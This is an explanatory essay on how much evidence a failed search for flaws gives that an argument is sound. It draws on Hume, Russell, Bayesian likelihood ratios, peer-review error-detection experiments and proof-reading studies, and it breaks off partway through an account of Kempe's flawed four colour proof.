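# Is failing to find holes in an argument good evidence that it is sound?

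## What does it mean to fail to find a hole in an argument?

An argument is a set of claims, called premises, that someone puts forward in support of another claim, the conclusion. People usually test an argument by looking for flaws, as a referee does with a mathematician's proof or a juror with a barrister's closing speech. Often they find none, and must either accept the conclusion or keep doubting an argument they cannot fault. Which is reasonable depends on how much they can learn about the argument from an unsuccessful search.

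*Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes this failure from the perspective of the person winning the argument. The writer expects that they could out-argue an uneducated person on most topics, until that person admitted that everything fits together and that they can't explain the mistake, but said they were still sure there was one. The writer adds that experts could do the same to the writer.

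### Premises, steps and holes

The bakery on the corner is closed every Sunday afternoon. Today is Sunday. So the bakery will be closed this afternoon. The first two sentences of this argument are its premises and the third is its conclusion. The argument is valid, which means that its premises cannot both be true while its conclusion is false. A valid argument can still have false premises. If today is Saturday, the argument is still valid, but it doesn't show that the bakery will be closed. An argument is sound, in the strict sense, when it is valid and its premises are true, so a sound argument always has a true conclusion.

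A hole, or flaw, is whatever stops an argument from being sound. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an online essay about how people answer logical proofs, identifies two kinds. A premise may be false, or a step may misapply the rules of inference, so that the conclusion does not follow. For example, someone might argue that a bakery is closed every Sunday afternoon and is closed this afternoon, so today is Sunday. The first premise would be false if the bakery had started opening on Sunday afternoons last month. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the bakery may also be closed on Wednesday afternoons.

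Most arguments outside mathematics and logic are meant to support their conclusions without proving them. "The bakery has opened every Saturday morning for ten years, and tomorrow is Saturday, so it will open tomorrow morning" is not valid, because the bakery could stay closed tomorrow even if both premises are true. People still call such an argument sound, in a looser sense, when the premises support the conclusion as strongly as the person making the argument claims. Ten years of Saturdays may be enough to conclude that the bakery will almost certainly open tomorrow, but not that it is certain to.

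Most scientific, legal and historical arguments are of this looser sort, and they can also fail because they leave out something relevant. Suppose a notice on the bakery door says that the owner is away for the week. Every premise is still true, but the argument no longer supports its conclusion. A reader who checks it line by line will find nothing wrong, because the problem is a fact the argument omits. New information can undermine a valid argument only by showing that one of its premises is false.

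An objection is a claim that an argument has a hole, and that claim can be mistaken. A neighbour might object that the bakery keeps special hours on public holidays, and be told that the holiday is next week. That reply could also be mistaken, if it has the date wrong. Counting objections or replies therefore doesn't measure an argument's soundness, because an argument without a hole may attract dozens of objections, while the objections to a flawed argument may all miss the hole.

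### Doubting the argument and doubting the conclusion

Finding a hole in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false. The person who inferred from a closed door that it was Sunday reasoned badly but may have been right about the day. In a passage from *Good and Real* quoted in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, Gary Drescher distinguishes two ways of rebutting an argument. To "invalidate" it, in his broad use of the word, is to show that a premise is false or that a step does not follow. The argument then no longer gives a reason to believe its conclusion, though there may be other reasons. To "counter" it is to offer a different argument for the opposite conclusion. A counterargument may persuade people, but it does not show what, if anything, is wrong with the original argument. Drescher thinks that people who miss this difference keep answering each other's arguments by repeating their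 own.

Reasoning from the conclusion back to the argument is safer. A sound argument in the strict sense always has a true conclusion, so anyone who is certain that the conclusion is false can be just as certain that the argument has a hole, even without finding it. Drescher compares this to adding up a table of numbers by rows and then by columns and getting different totals. At least one of the calculations must contain an error, but the mismatch doesn't show where. Likewise, if two seemingly airtight arguments reach contradictory conclusions, at least one of them must have a hole, but the contradiction doesn't show where it is.

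So a reader can know that an argument has a hole without knowing where it is. But readers are seldom certain that a conclusion is false. More often they find it hard to believe, and philosophers disagree about how far that entitles anyone to reject the argument. When an argument is sound only in the looser sense, even a conclusion known to be false is weaker evidence of a hole, because a good argument that something will probably happen is compatible with its not happening.

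### Hume on Berkeley, Russell on the ontological argument

Philosophers have known the puzzle for centuries. Early in the eighteenth century, George Berkeley argued that there is no material world apart from the minds that perceive it. Hume set out a version of this reasoning in "Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy", the closing section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He wrote that modern thinkers agree that qualities such as heat, colour and hardness exist in the perceiver's mind, not in objects. But people get their idea of extension, or taking up space, entirely from sight and touch, and so through those same qualities. Extension must then be in the mind too, which leaves almost nothing of matter.

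Hume rejected one possible reply, that the mind forms the idea of extension by abstraction, setting aside everything that can be seen or felt. He argued that nobody can conceive of an extended thing that is neither visible nor tangible, just as nobody can conceive of a triangle whose sides have no particular proportions. In a note he credited the argument to Berkeley and wrote that Berkeley's arguments in general "admit of no answer and produce no conviction". He thought they caused only momentary amazement and confusion.

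Burnham (2006), answering a question from a member of the public on the website AskPhilosophers, reads Hume's remark as a point about psychology, not as a claim that the arguments must contain a mistake because nobody believes them. On this reading, Hume held that scepticism is rationally possible but psychologically impossible. The rest of Hume's text supports Burnham. Hume allowed that sceptical principles are hard or even impossible to refute in academic debate, and he thought they had little effect because human nature overpowers them as soon as people return to ordinary life.

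Hume did hint at where a hole might be. When he summed up the argument, he made its result depend on whether it really is a principle of reason that all sensible qualities are in the mind. He had described this premise as universally accepted and had given no argument for it. Readers have little reason to look for a hole in a premise that everyone around them accepts.

In the same section, Hume discusses a case that turned out differently. Geometers had shown that a line can be divided endlessly into smaller parts. Hume could find no fault in their demonstrations, which he called clear and natural, but he thought no priestly dogma had ever shocked common sense more than their conclusion. Mathematicians now routinely treat the lines they study as infinitely divisible, whether or not physical space is. Hume's failure to find a hole was a better guide here than his sense that the conclusion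 was absurd.

Bertrand Russell's example was the ontological argument for the existence of God, which the monk Anselm of Canterbury published in 1078. Russell's short version, from *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945) and reproduced in *The Ontological Argument*, defines God as the greatest possible object of thought. If an object of thought does not exist, another exactly like it that does exist is greater. So the greatest object of thought must exist, since otherwise something greater would be possible. Many people who first meet this argument feel that it is a trick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, Russell observed that it is much easier to be persuaded that such arguments are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them. The entry gives this as part of the reason they have fascinated philosophers for almost a thousand years.

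Russell's remark goes further than Hume's. Hume reported that he could neither answer Berkeley nor believe him. Russell described people who are confident that there is a hole but cannot point to it. His own career is a fair example, as Landini (2010) recounts in *Russell and the Ontological Argument*. As a student in 1894, Russell declared the ontological argument sound. By 1905 he had changed his mind. In "On Denoting" he judged a version close to Descartes's to be valid, but thought it failed as a proof because nobody had proved the premise that there is a most perfect being. Forty years later, in the *History*, he judged the argument invalid. He stayed confident that the argument failed, but his explanations of why contradict each other, at least on the surface.

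The 1905 verdict also shows a limit of the word "sound". An argument begs the question when it assumes what it sets out to prove. If that assumption is true and the steps are valid, the argument is sound by the strict definition, but it doesn't help anyone who already doubted the conclusion.

Landini also shows how small a hole can be. On one reconstruction, Anselm's reasoning establishes only that there cannot be a God who does not exist. That sounds very similar to the claim that God must exist, but it is much weaker. Similarly, there cannot be a winner of tonight's race who did not win it, but it does not follow that anyone will win, because the organisers may call the race off.

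### Three kinds of failed search

In a failed search, someone looks for a hole in an argument and doesn't find one. People apply this idea to at least three experiences, which could differ a good deal as evidence that the argument is sound.

In the simplest case, a reader looks for a flaw and finds none. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the reader knows about the subject, how long they spent, and whether they wanted to find a flaw. Readers can judge some of this well, such as whether they skipped the appendix. But if they missed a flaw because they lacked some knowledge, they are badly placed to recognize that they needed it.

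A reader may instead rely on experts having looked and found nothing. Specialists know where arguments in their field tend to go wrong, and many of them may have approached the same argument from different directions. But an outsider rarely knows whether or how they searched. If no refutation is in print, many specialists may have tried and failed to find one, or none may have thought the argument worth examining. Experts can also all miss the same flaw. If Hume was right that all the thinkers of his day placed colour and heat in the mind, then even a hundred of them examining Berkeley's argument would have left that premise unquestioned.

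A reader may also find objections, only to learn that the argument's defenders had already answered each one. These are pre-answered objections. The reader learns most directly that the defenders have heard them before, which is likely with any argument that has circulated for long, whether or not it is sound.

The ontological argument is an example of an argument that fails as a proof even though an objection to it also fails. Gaunilo, a monk, objected that Anselm's reasoning would also prove the existence of a perfect lost island. Anselm replied that his reasoning applies only to the concept of God, so anyone who thinks of the island objection today will find that he answered it more than nine hundred years ago. Landini finds some merit in Anselm's reply when the argument is put in one careful modern form, but shows that this form begs the question, because one of its premises is logically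 equivalent to its conclusion.

A reply is itself an argument, with premises and steps that may be faulty. A reader who accepts ten replies has searched for holes ten more times and found none, and probably spent less time on each reply than on the original argument.

### What else could explain a failed search

A search for a hole in an argument may fail because there isn't one. How strongly the failure supports that explanation depends on how likely the search was to fail even if there were a hole, which could happen for three main reasons.

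Motivated reasoning is thinking steered by a person's wishes. Long before psychologists studied it, Hume complained that most people see things from only one side, have no idea of any opposing argument, and rush into the principles they already favor because hesitation is uncomfortable. Someone who reads this way hardly looks for holes at all. An able reader who wants to believe the argument may find holes but use the same skill to compose replies, patching each hole as it appears and then sincerely reporting that none is left.

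An argument can be too long for even an impartial reader to check fully. Someone who checks twenty pages of a four-hundred-page case and finds no holes has learned only about those twenty pages. Long disputes make this worse because every objection brings a reply, which the next reader also has to check.

The remaining explanation for failing to find a hole is that the arguer knows far more than the reader. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes an example from the essayist's own reading. Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory seemed obviously right, then the rebuttals did, then the rebuttals of the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. The essay concludes that if false arguments in a field sound just as convincing to a reader as true ones, the reader should ignore how convincing an argument in that field sounds. The essayist applies this to notoriously deceptive arguments in unfamiliar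 fields and trusts their own reason in most other cases.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If readers miss a hole because of motivated reasoning, people who dislike the conclusion should find what people who like it overlook. If readers miss it because there is too much to check, more hours or more readers should help. If they miss it because the arguer knows more than they do, extra hours may only lead to more rounds of rebuttal, and the person most likely to find the hole is a critic who knows as much as the arguer.

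## How much should a failed search change your mind?

Suppose a reader checks 200 arguments, of which 100 are sound and 100 have a hole. The reader finds the hole in 30 of the flawed arguments and wrongly reports one in 10 of the sound arguments. That leaves 160 arguments in which the reader found nothing wrong, 90 of them sound and 70 flawed. Failing to find a hole in an argument therefore raises the chance that it is sound from 50% to 56%.

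A more skilled reader goes through the same 200 arguments and misses only 5 of the flawed ones, while again objecting to 10 sound ones. That leaves 90 sound arguments and 5 flawed ones in which this reader finds no flaw, so each is about 95% likely to be sound. Finding no flaw may feel the same to both readers, but it is stronger evidence when the skilled reader does the searching, because that reader rarely misses a flaw.

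### The likelihood ratio

The detection rate, d, is the probability that a search finds a hole when there is one. It is 0.3 for the weaker reader and 0.95 for the skilled one. The false alarm rate, f, is the probability that a search reports a hole when there is none, which is 0.1 for both. So a sound argument gets through the search with probability 1 − f, and a flawed one with probability 1 − d. Dividing the sound argument's chance by the flawed argument's chance gives the likelihood ratio of a failed search, which is how many times more probable the failure is if the argument is sound than if it is not:

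likelihood ratio = (1 − f) / (1 − d)

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Here, the reader multiplies the odds that the argument is sound (the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it is not) by the ratio. For the weaker reader the ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, so someone who starts at 50% goes from odds of 1 to odds of about 1.3, or 56%. The table keeps f at 0.1 and varies d.

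| Detection rate (d) | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after starting at 50% | Confidence after starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 56% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 2.25 | 69% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 18 | 95% | 49% |
| 0.99 | 90 | 99% | 83% |

The last column is for an argument that the reader thinks is almost certainly flawed, perhaps because its conclusion is hard to believe. Even at d = 0.95, a failed search raises the reader's confidence that the argument is sound to only 49%. Out of 1,000 such arguments, 950 have a hole. The reader misses the hole in 5% of those, or about 48, which is close to the number of sound arguments that the reader passes.

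In the top row, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, so the search gives no evidence about whether the argument is sound. Someone who objects to one argument in ten because of its typesetting is in this position, however long they spend reading. If d is lower than f, a failed search is a reason to doubt the argument. This could happen to a reader who treats honest qualifications as weaknesses and confident claims as strengths.

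A reader who raises many false alarms will seldom approve an argument, but their approval can still be strong evidence that it is sound. For example, a reader who objects to half of all sound arguments and 95% of flawed ones approves 50% of the sound ones and 5% of the flawed ones, so their approval has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of soundness.

Hardly anyone knows their own d. Experimenters can estimate it by planting flaws in texts and counting how many readers find them, but d varies with the material. Someone may catch nearly every arithmetic error but miss almost every false premise about medieval trade.

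### Absence of evidence

If finding a hole would lower a reader's confidence in an argument, not finding one must raise it at least a little. The weaker reader reports a hole in 40 of the 200 arguments, and 10 of those 40 are sound, so a reported hole lowers confidence from 50% to 25%. This happens in one search in five, and the other four each raise confidence by about 6 points, so the average change is zero. This is called conservation of expected evidence. If it did not hold, the reader could predict which way their opinion would move, and should have moved it already.

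So nobody can consistently treat a hole as strong evidence against an argument and the failure to find one as no evidence at all. Someone who decides in advance to explain away every objection also can't gain any confidence from doing so. The online essay *The failure of counter-arguments argument* applies this principle to criticisms of the case for AI risk.

The gain may be tiny, though. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, discussed the example of fossils in 2009. A fossil intermediate between two species is evidence that they share an ancestor, so failing to find one has to count against a shared ancestor. But it counts for very little, because few organisms leave fossils and people have searched only a little of the rock. They were likely to find no intermediate whether or not the species shared an ancestor.

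Some philosophers doubt that probabilities explain why scientists reason from absence. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer criticises the view that absence counts when researchers would strongly expect to find something if it were there. Scientists who study the deep past typically have no such expectation, but they argue from absence anyway. Brewer defends these arguments, even when they are weak, because they give scientists a framework for investigating related hypotheses. The arguments can still count as weak evidence under the likelihood ratio, which requires only that a find be more probable if the thing is there than if it isn't.

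Logic textbooks list reasoning from a lack of disproof as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance, which dates back to John Locke. A stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. But it can be a good argument to say that a drug is safe because no one has found side effects. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that the textbook examples are weak, not unsound. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, say the ghost argument is so weak because people think that tests for ghosts would be bad at detecting them, and because they find ghosts improbable to begin with.

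For the drug example, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, use a formula equivalent to the one above, with d as "sensitivity" and 1 − f as "selectivity". If the drug is initially 50% likely to be toxic and the test is better than chance, finding a toxic effect is stronger evidence of toxicity than finding none is of safety when selectivity is higher than sensitivity. Likewise, a hole reported by the weaker reader makes the argument 75% likely to be flawed, while a failed search by that reader makes it only 56% likely to be sound.

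To see whether people reason this way, Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to read short dialogues and rate from 0 to 10 how convinced one of the speakers should be. Arguments for negative claims scored slightly lower than arguments for positive ones (4.3 against 4.5). The source's reliability mattered far more. Ratings averaged 5.6 when the evidence came from a reliable source, such as a research body, and 3.2 when it came from an unreliable one, such as street interviews on television. People's judgements therefore move in the direction the theory predicts, but the ratings don't show whether they move by the right amount.

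The same researchers give an example that helps in judging the claim that nobody has refuted an argument. Someone organising a staff picnic reports that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. This means Smith is coming if everyone has replied to the invitation, but it means nothing if no one has replied yet. Likewise, the lack of a published refutation is weak evidence that an argument is sound if experts who find holes seldom publish them.

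### Where the remaining doubt goes

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic with 228 people aboard. Searchers took six days to find the first debris. Ships then spent a month listening for the flight recorders' beacons and heard nothing. Sonar searches in August 2009 and the spring of 2010 also failed. The French accident investigators then asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreck probably lay, taking all these failures into account.

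*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the analysts extended the same calculation to many possible hiding places. They represented the possible locations as 75,000 weighted points. For each failed search, they multiplied every point's weight by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. This shifted weight from places the searchers had covered well to the others. In 2011 a new search guided by the resulting map found the wreck within a week.

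*Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that, judging by the maps, the ships listening for the plane's beacons seem to have passed over the crash site. If the later searchers had ruled that area out, they would not have found the wreck.

A reader can do the same with the parts of an argument. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an argument is sound, a 25% chance that its main premise is false, and a 25% chance that one of its steps is faulty. Suppose also that the reader would notice a faulty step 90% of the time but a false premise only 10% of the time, and would never raise a false alarm. After a failed search, the chance that the argument is sound rises to 67%, and the chance of a faulty step drops to 3%, but the chance of a false premise rises from 25% to 30%. The reader should therefore trust the argument more but also suspect the premise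 more. Hume's contemporaries may have been in this position with Berkeley's premise about colour and heat.

### Many readers with the same blind spot

More readers ought to help. If ten readers each have a 70% chance of missing a hole, and their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If each also has a 10% false alarm rate, the likelihood ratio when all ten find nothing is about 12. Ten mediocre readers then provide almost as much evidence as the single skilled one.

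But readers with the same training can share blind spots. Suppose none of them can see one flaw in five. If they never raise false alarms, a sound argument always passes and a flawed one passes at least one time in five, so the ratio cannot exceed 5. False alarms don't raise this limit, because they are as common for a sound argument as for one whose flaw the readers can't see. If each reader catches 30% of the visible flaws, ten readers bring the ratio to 3.8 and twenty bring it to 4.9, and a thousand more would add almost nothing. A ratio of 5 raises confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to 83%, or from 5% to 21%.

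Unanimity can even weaken a case. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, modelled police line-ups in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They added a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If the initial probability of guilt is 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. After the first few, each further identification lowers the probability, because in a fair line-up somebody would probably have disagreed by then. The researchers see the same logic in a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court that unanimously condemned a defendant to death had to acquit.

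The same model applies to readers. A hundred careful people with a false alarm rate of 0.1 would almost certainly raise some mistaken objections to a sound argument. If none of them objects, they probably weren't reading critically. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the whole group approves whatever it sees, and that otherwise each reader has a d of 0.3. The likelihood ratio then peaks at about 14.5 with 15 or 16 silent readers, and falls almost to 1 by a hundred. So if an argument has been widely read, a few bad objections are better evidence that it is sound than no objections at all.

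### An author who revises until readers find nothing

A failed search should not change a reader's mind if the author has already tested drafts on people much like the reader and rewritten whatever they objected to until they had no objections left. Suppose that such people always notice the same 30 out of every 100 flaws and never notice the other 70, so their detection rate on ordinary texts is 0.3. The author repairs or disguises every flaw they notice, leaving only flaws that they cannot see, so the reader's detection rate on the finished text is zero. The author has also removed whatever would have set off a false alarm. The reader will therefore find nothing whether or not the argument is sound, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.

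In practice the test readers will differ somewhat from the eventual reader, so d falls towards zero without reaching it. This can happen even when the author is sincere, because sincere authors also revise. If they repair real holes, the finished argument deserves more confidence than the first draft. But that added confidence comes from knowing how the author worked, so a reader could have had it before opening the text.

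Readers can also do this filtering themselves. If they pass on only the arguments they can't fault, the arguments that spread furthest will be those whose flaws, if any, are hard for people like them to see. A failed search is stronger evidence that an argument is sound when it includes a check that earlier readers did not make, such as looking up the sources.

### Severe tests

Some philosophers of science think evidence requires more than a likelihood ratio above 1. According to Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, data count as evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, one that it probably would not have passed so well if it were false. Mayo (2004) gives a version that fits failed searches especially closely: finding no error is a good indication that none is present if the test very probably would have detected one.

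By this standard, the severity of a failed search is roughly d. The weaker reader's failure to find a flaw is slight evidence on the likelihood view, but on Mayo's view the search was a poor test, because seven in ten flawed arguments would have passed it. Sincerely trying to find flaws is not enough to make a search a good test.

Severity measures how well someone has tested a claim, not how probable the claim is. The skilled reader who starts at 5% and ends at 49% has tested the argument severely, but still has no more reason to call it sound than flawed. People who say that an argument has "survived scrutiny" may mean either that it has passed a hard test or that it is probably right, and in this case only the first is true.

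Mayo replies to van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who propose a version of severity based on Bayes' theorem. They hold that once the data are collected, the strength of the evidence depends only on how probable the data are under each hypothesis. Mayo objects that this ignores how researchers selected their data and hypotheses. Someone who tries many hypotheses and reports the one that fits best can produce a large likelihood ratio for an effect that isn't there.

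The two sides can agree about the author who revises against the reader. A reader who knows about the revisions will use the detection rate for revised texts and get a likelihood ratio of about 1, and Mayo would also say the argument has passed no real test. If the reader doesn't know about the revisions, they will use the wrong d and overestimate the evidence.

Mayo also warns against comparing a claim with only one rival. One white swan is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it does little to rule out other percentages. Similarly, someone who rechecks an argument's arithmetic and finds no mistake has learned almost nothing about whether the premises are true. If we use d to estimate how likely the whole argument is to be sound, it has to cover every way the argument could fail.

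### Failing to find an alternative

Physicists sometimes defend a theory they can't yet test, such as string theory, by arguing that nobody has found another that meets the same requirements. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask whether this failure is evidence for the theory. They reason that scientists are less likely to find an alternative if few exist. And if few exist, the theory scientists did find is more likely to be empirically adequate, meaning it agrees with all past and future observations. They prove from five assumptions that the failure to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory is adequate. The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain that there are.

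Their proof doesn't show that the increase is large, and they point out that scientists may have found no alternative because the problem is too hard for them. The failure may support that explanation more than it supports the theory. Suppose there is a 10% chance that no alternative exists and, independently, a 50% chance that the problem is hard. If alternatives exist, scientists have an 80% chance of finding one when the problem is easy and 10% when it is hard. When they find none, the probability that no alternative exists rises from 10% to 17%, while the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 76%.

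*A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) shows that one of the theorem's assumptions is unnecessary, because a more general version holds even if the number of alternatives depends on how complex the problem is. A more basic objection comes from van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, who questions the assumption that a theory is more probable when it has fewer rivals. Scientists do not draw theories at random like lottery tickets. Van Basshuysen argues that anyone who thinks only empirical evidence can support a theory will reject this assumption, so the proof begs the question against them.

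Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample in which ruling out one of ten equally probable hypotheses makes some of the remaining nine less probable. But the calculation counts the same evidence twice. It uses the elimination to lower the probability of a background hypothesis, adjusts the remaining nine to match, and then adjusts them again for the same elimination. Applying Bayes' theorem once raises all nine from 10% to about 11%. The general objection doesn't depend on this example.

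The size of the effect is also in dispute. Menon (2018) argues in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* that the formal argument cannot guarantee more than a negligible increase in probability. Dawid (2021) replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the starting probabilities needed for a significant increase are plausible in a successful research field. The 2014 paper had already suggested using a field's record as evidence. If similar theories have repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and there may be few to the new theory as well. Dawid and colleagues concede that this doesn't work for philosophical theories, which have no record of empirical tests. The lack of a rival may still be some evidence for a philosophical theory, but we can't use such a record to estimate how much.

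## How often do careful readers miss a flaw that is there?

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by sending them papers with planted errors. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote up an imaginary trial of a migraine drug and put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. About 200 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent back reports, and two thirds of them did not notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. Reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors on average, those who asked for a revision found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%.

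In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that the *BMJ* had agreed to publish, inserted eight errors of method, analysis and interpretation, and sent it to about 400 reviewers. Those who replied found two errors on average. Martyn (2011) retold the experiment in *Peer review* as a conversation between a journal editor and Socrates. The editor admits that a few reviewers commented on four or five of the errors, more found one or two, and "quite a lot didn't detect any".

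*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes the largest experiment, which gave 607 *BMJ* reviewers the same three reports of randomised trials, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They caught about 30% of the major errors, the same rate as the weaker reader in the earlier example of 200 arguments. They spent nearly two hours on a review on average, so they weren't skimming.

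The flaw reviewers noticed most often was the trial's biased assignment of patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper pointed this out, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. As in Baxt's experiment, the reviewers who judged the paper most favorably had noticed the fewest flaws. A report that finds no flaws is therefore evidence about the reviewer as well as the paper, and a second such report from the same person should count for less than the first.

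### Training, checklists and stopping early

The *BMJ* trial, reported in Schroter, Black and colleagues' *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), also tested whether training helps. Some reviewers attended a one-day workshop, others worked through a package at home, and a control group did neither. On the next paper, the home learners found on average 3.14 of the nine major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the control group 2.13. Six months later the difference was no longer clear. About four in five of the trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve, so training may have raised their confidence more than their detection rate.

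The systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with 616 reviewers in total. It found no effect on the quality of their reports, although the estimate was imprecise. Performance on narrower tasks may be easier to improve. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers who had training and an online checklist were better than journals' usual process at noticing when a trial report left out required information. But a checklist only helps with flaws its designers thought of.

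The 30% figure is the chance of catching one particular error. A reviewer who catches each of nine errors 29% of the time, independently, has a 95% chance of catching at least one. Some reviewers also stop looking once they have found enough to condemn a paper. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one of the *BMJ*'s reviewers recalled telling the journal that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listing three, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted more. In a count of errors found, that reviewer would have scored three out of eight.

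So reviewers catch badly flawed papers more often than the number of errors they find would suggest. But about a quarter of the untrained reviewers in Schroter's trial did not recommend rejecting the second paper, which had nine major errors. If a paper has only one flaw, the rate at which reviewers find any single error is a better guide to how often they will catch it.

None of these experiments measured false alarms, because nobody sent the reviewers a clean version for comparison. A 1982 study by the psychologists Peters and Ceci comes closest. They took 12 papers that psychology journals had already published, changed the authors' names and institutions, and resubmitted each one to the journal that had printed it. Three journals recognised their paper. Eight of the other nine rejected theirs, often citing serious flaws in method. Either the second set of reviewers raised false alarms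 or the first set had missed real flaws, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

### Students and mathematicians judging proofs

Mathematical proofs make both kinds of mistake easier to measure, since there is usually a right answer. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, asked eight American undergraduates to judge whether four short arguments, written by earlier students, proved that a whole number is divisible by 3 if its square is. Only one of the four did.

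On first reading, the students rejected the flawed arguments in only 10 of 24 judgements, accepted them in 8 and were unsure in 6. The argument that fooled most students assumes that the number is a multiple of 3 and deduces that its square is too, which is the converse of the theorem. Every line of algebra looks reasonable, and one student liked this argument best of the four.

An interviewer then asked the students to explain their judgements and let them reread everything, without revealing which arguments were right. By the end they rejected the flawed arguments in 18 of 24 judgements, and all eight accepted the genuine proof. One student, who had read the backwards argument aloud and called it a proof, changed her mind after several questions and half a minute of silence. When Selden and Selden asked the students how they read proofs, their descriptions sounded thorough and competent,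 so a reader's account of how carefully they searched is a poor guide to d.

Readers can also reject a flawed argument for the wrong reason. Weber (2008) mentions an earlier study in which 6 of 13 undergraduates rejected a flawed proof in analysis, the theory behind calculus, but only 2 of them had a legitimate reason. The detection rate is 46% if every rejection counts, but 15% if only rejections for a legitimate reason count.

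In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock gave the Seldens' four arguments and two new ones to 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University. Three of the six arguments contained clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected these in all 36 of their judgements, while the undergraduates rejected them in 26 out of 54, which is no better than chance.

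One of the three was meant to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The conclusion is true, but the argument relies on the false claim that any number leaving a remainder of 1 must be divisible by a prime that does the same. For example, 21 leaves a remainder of 1, but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave 3. Eight of the 18 undergraduates accepted the argument.

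The mathematicians did not take significantly longer than the students. They spent less of their time on formulas and more on the words between them, and they looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, apparently to check how one followed from the other. They had a better idea of where to look, which extra time alone would not have given the students.

On the other three arguments the mathematicians split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6. Five of the 12 rejected the one that Selden and Selden had classed as a genuine proof, which is a false alarm rate of 42% if the Seldens were right. Inglis and Alcock chose not to mark such answers right or wrong, because some of the objections were about style or how much a proof can leave out. One mathematician, for example, complained that the ingredients were there but in the wrong order.

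The mathematicians may have disagreed because some saw problems that others missed, or because they had different standards. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, favour the second explanation. They showed 109 mathematicians a purported proof from undergraduate calculus, and opinion was again divided. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. When the researchers showed those who had accepted it an objection that other mathematicians had raised, most kept to their verdict. We'd expect this if they had already seen the gap and thought it harmless, though some may not have wanted to back down.

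These disagreements seem to occur mostly in unusual cases. For *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) had 94 mathematicians judge five arguments and found a strong consensus on the three that used standard methods. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that agreement on those three was above 98%, while 62% accepted a proof that relied on a computer and 39% accepted one that relied on a picture.

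### Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem

The arguments in these experiments fit on a page. In research mathematics, errors can go unnoticed for years, and the best-known example is a flawed proof about colouring maps. In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed to be enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border always differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof of this in the *American Journal of Mathematics* in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years.

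Kempe first showed, correctly, that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He then removed that region, coloured the rest of the map with four colours, and put the region back. If its neighbours used only three colours, it could have the fourth. If they used all four, he had to recolour some of them.

Suppose the missing region has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. The red neighbour belongs to a chain of all the regions you can reach from it by passing only through red and blue regions. If this chain doesn't include the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along it turns the red neighbour blue and frees red for the missing region. If the chain does include the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping green and yellow along the green-yellow chain that starts at the green neighbour then leaves the yellow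 neighbour unchanged and frees green. This reasoning is correct, and mathematicians still use these "Kempe chains".

With five neighbours, one colour may appear twice. If it is red, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps to remove both reds. He showed that each swap was safe on its own, because a wall of other colours kept its chain away from the remaining neighbours. But the first swap can recolour part of the wall that blocks the second chain. That chain can then pass through the gap, and the second swap turns another neighbour red.

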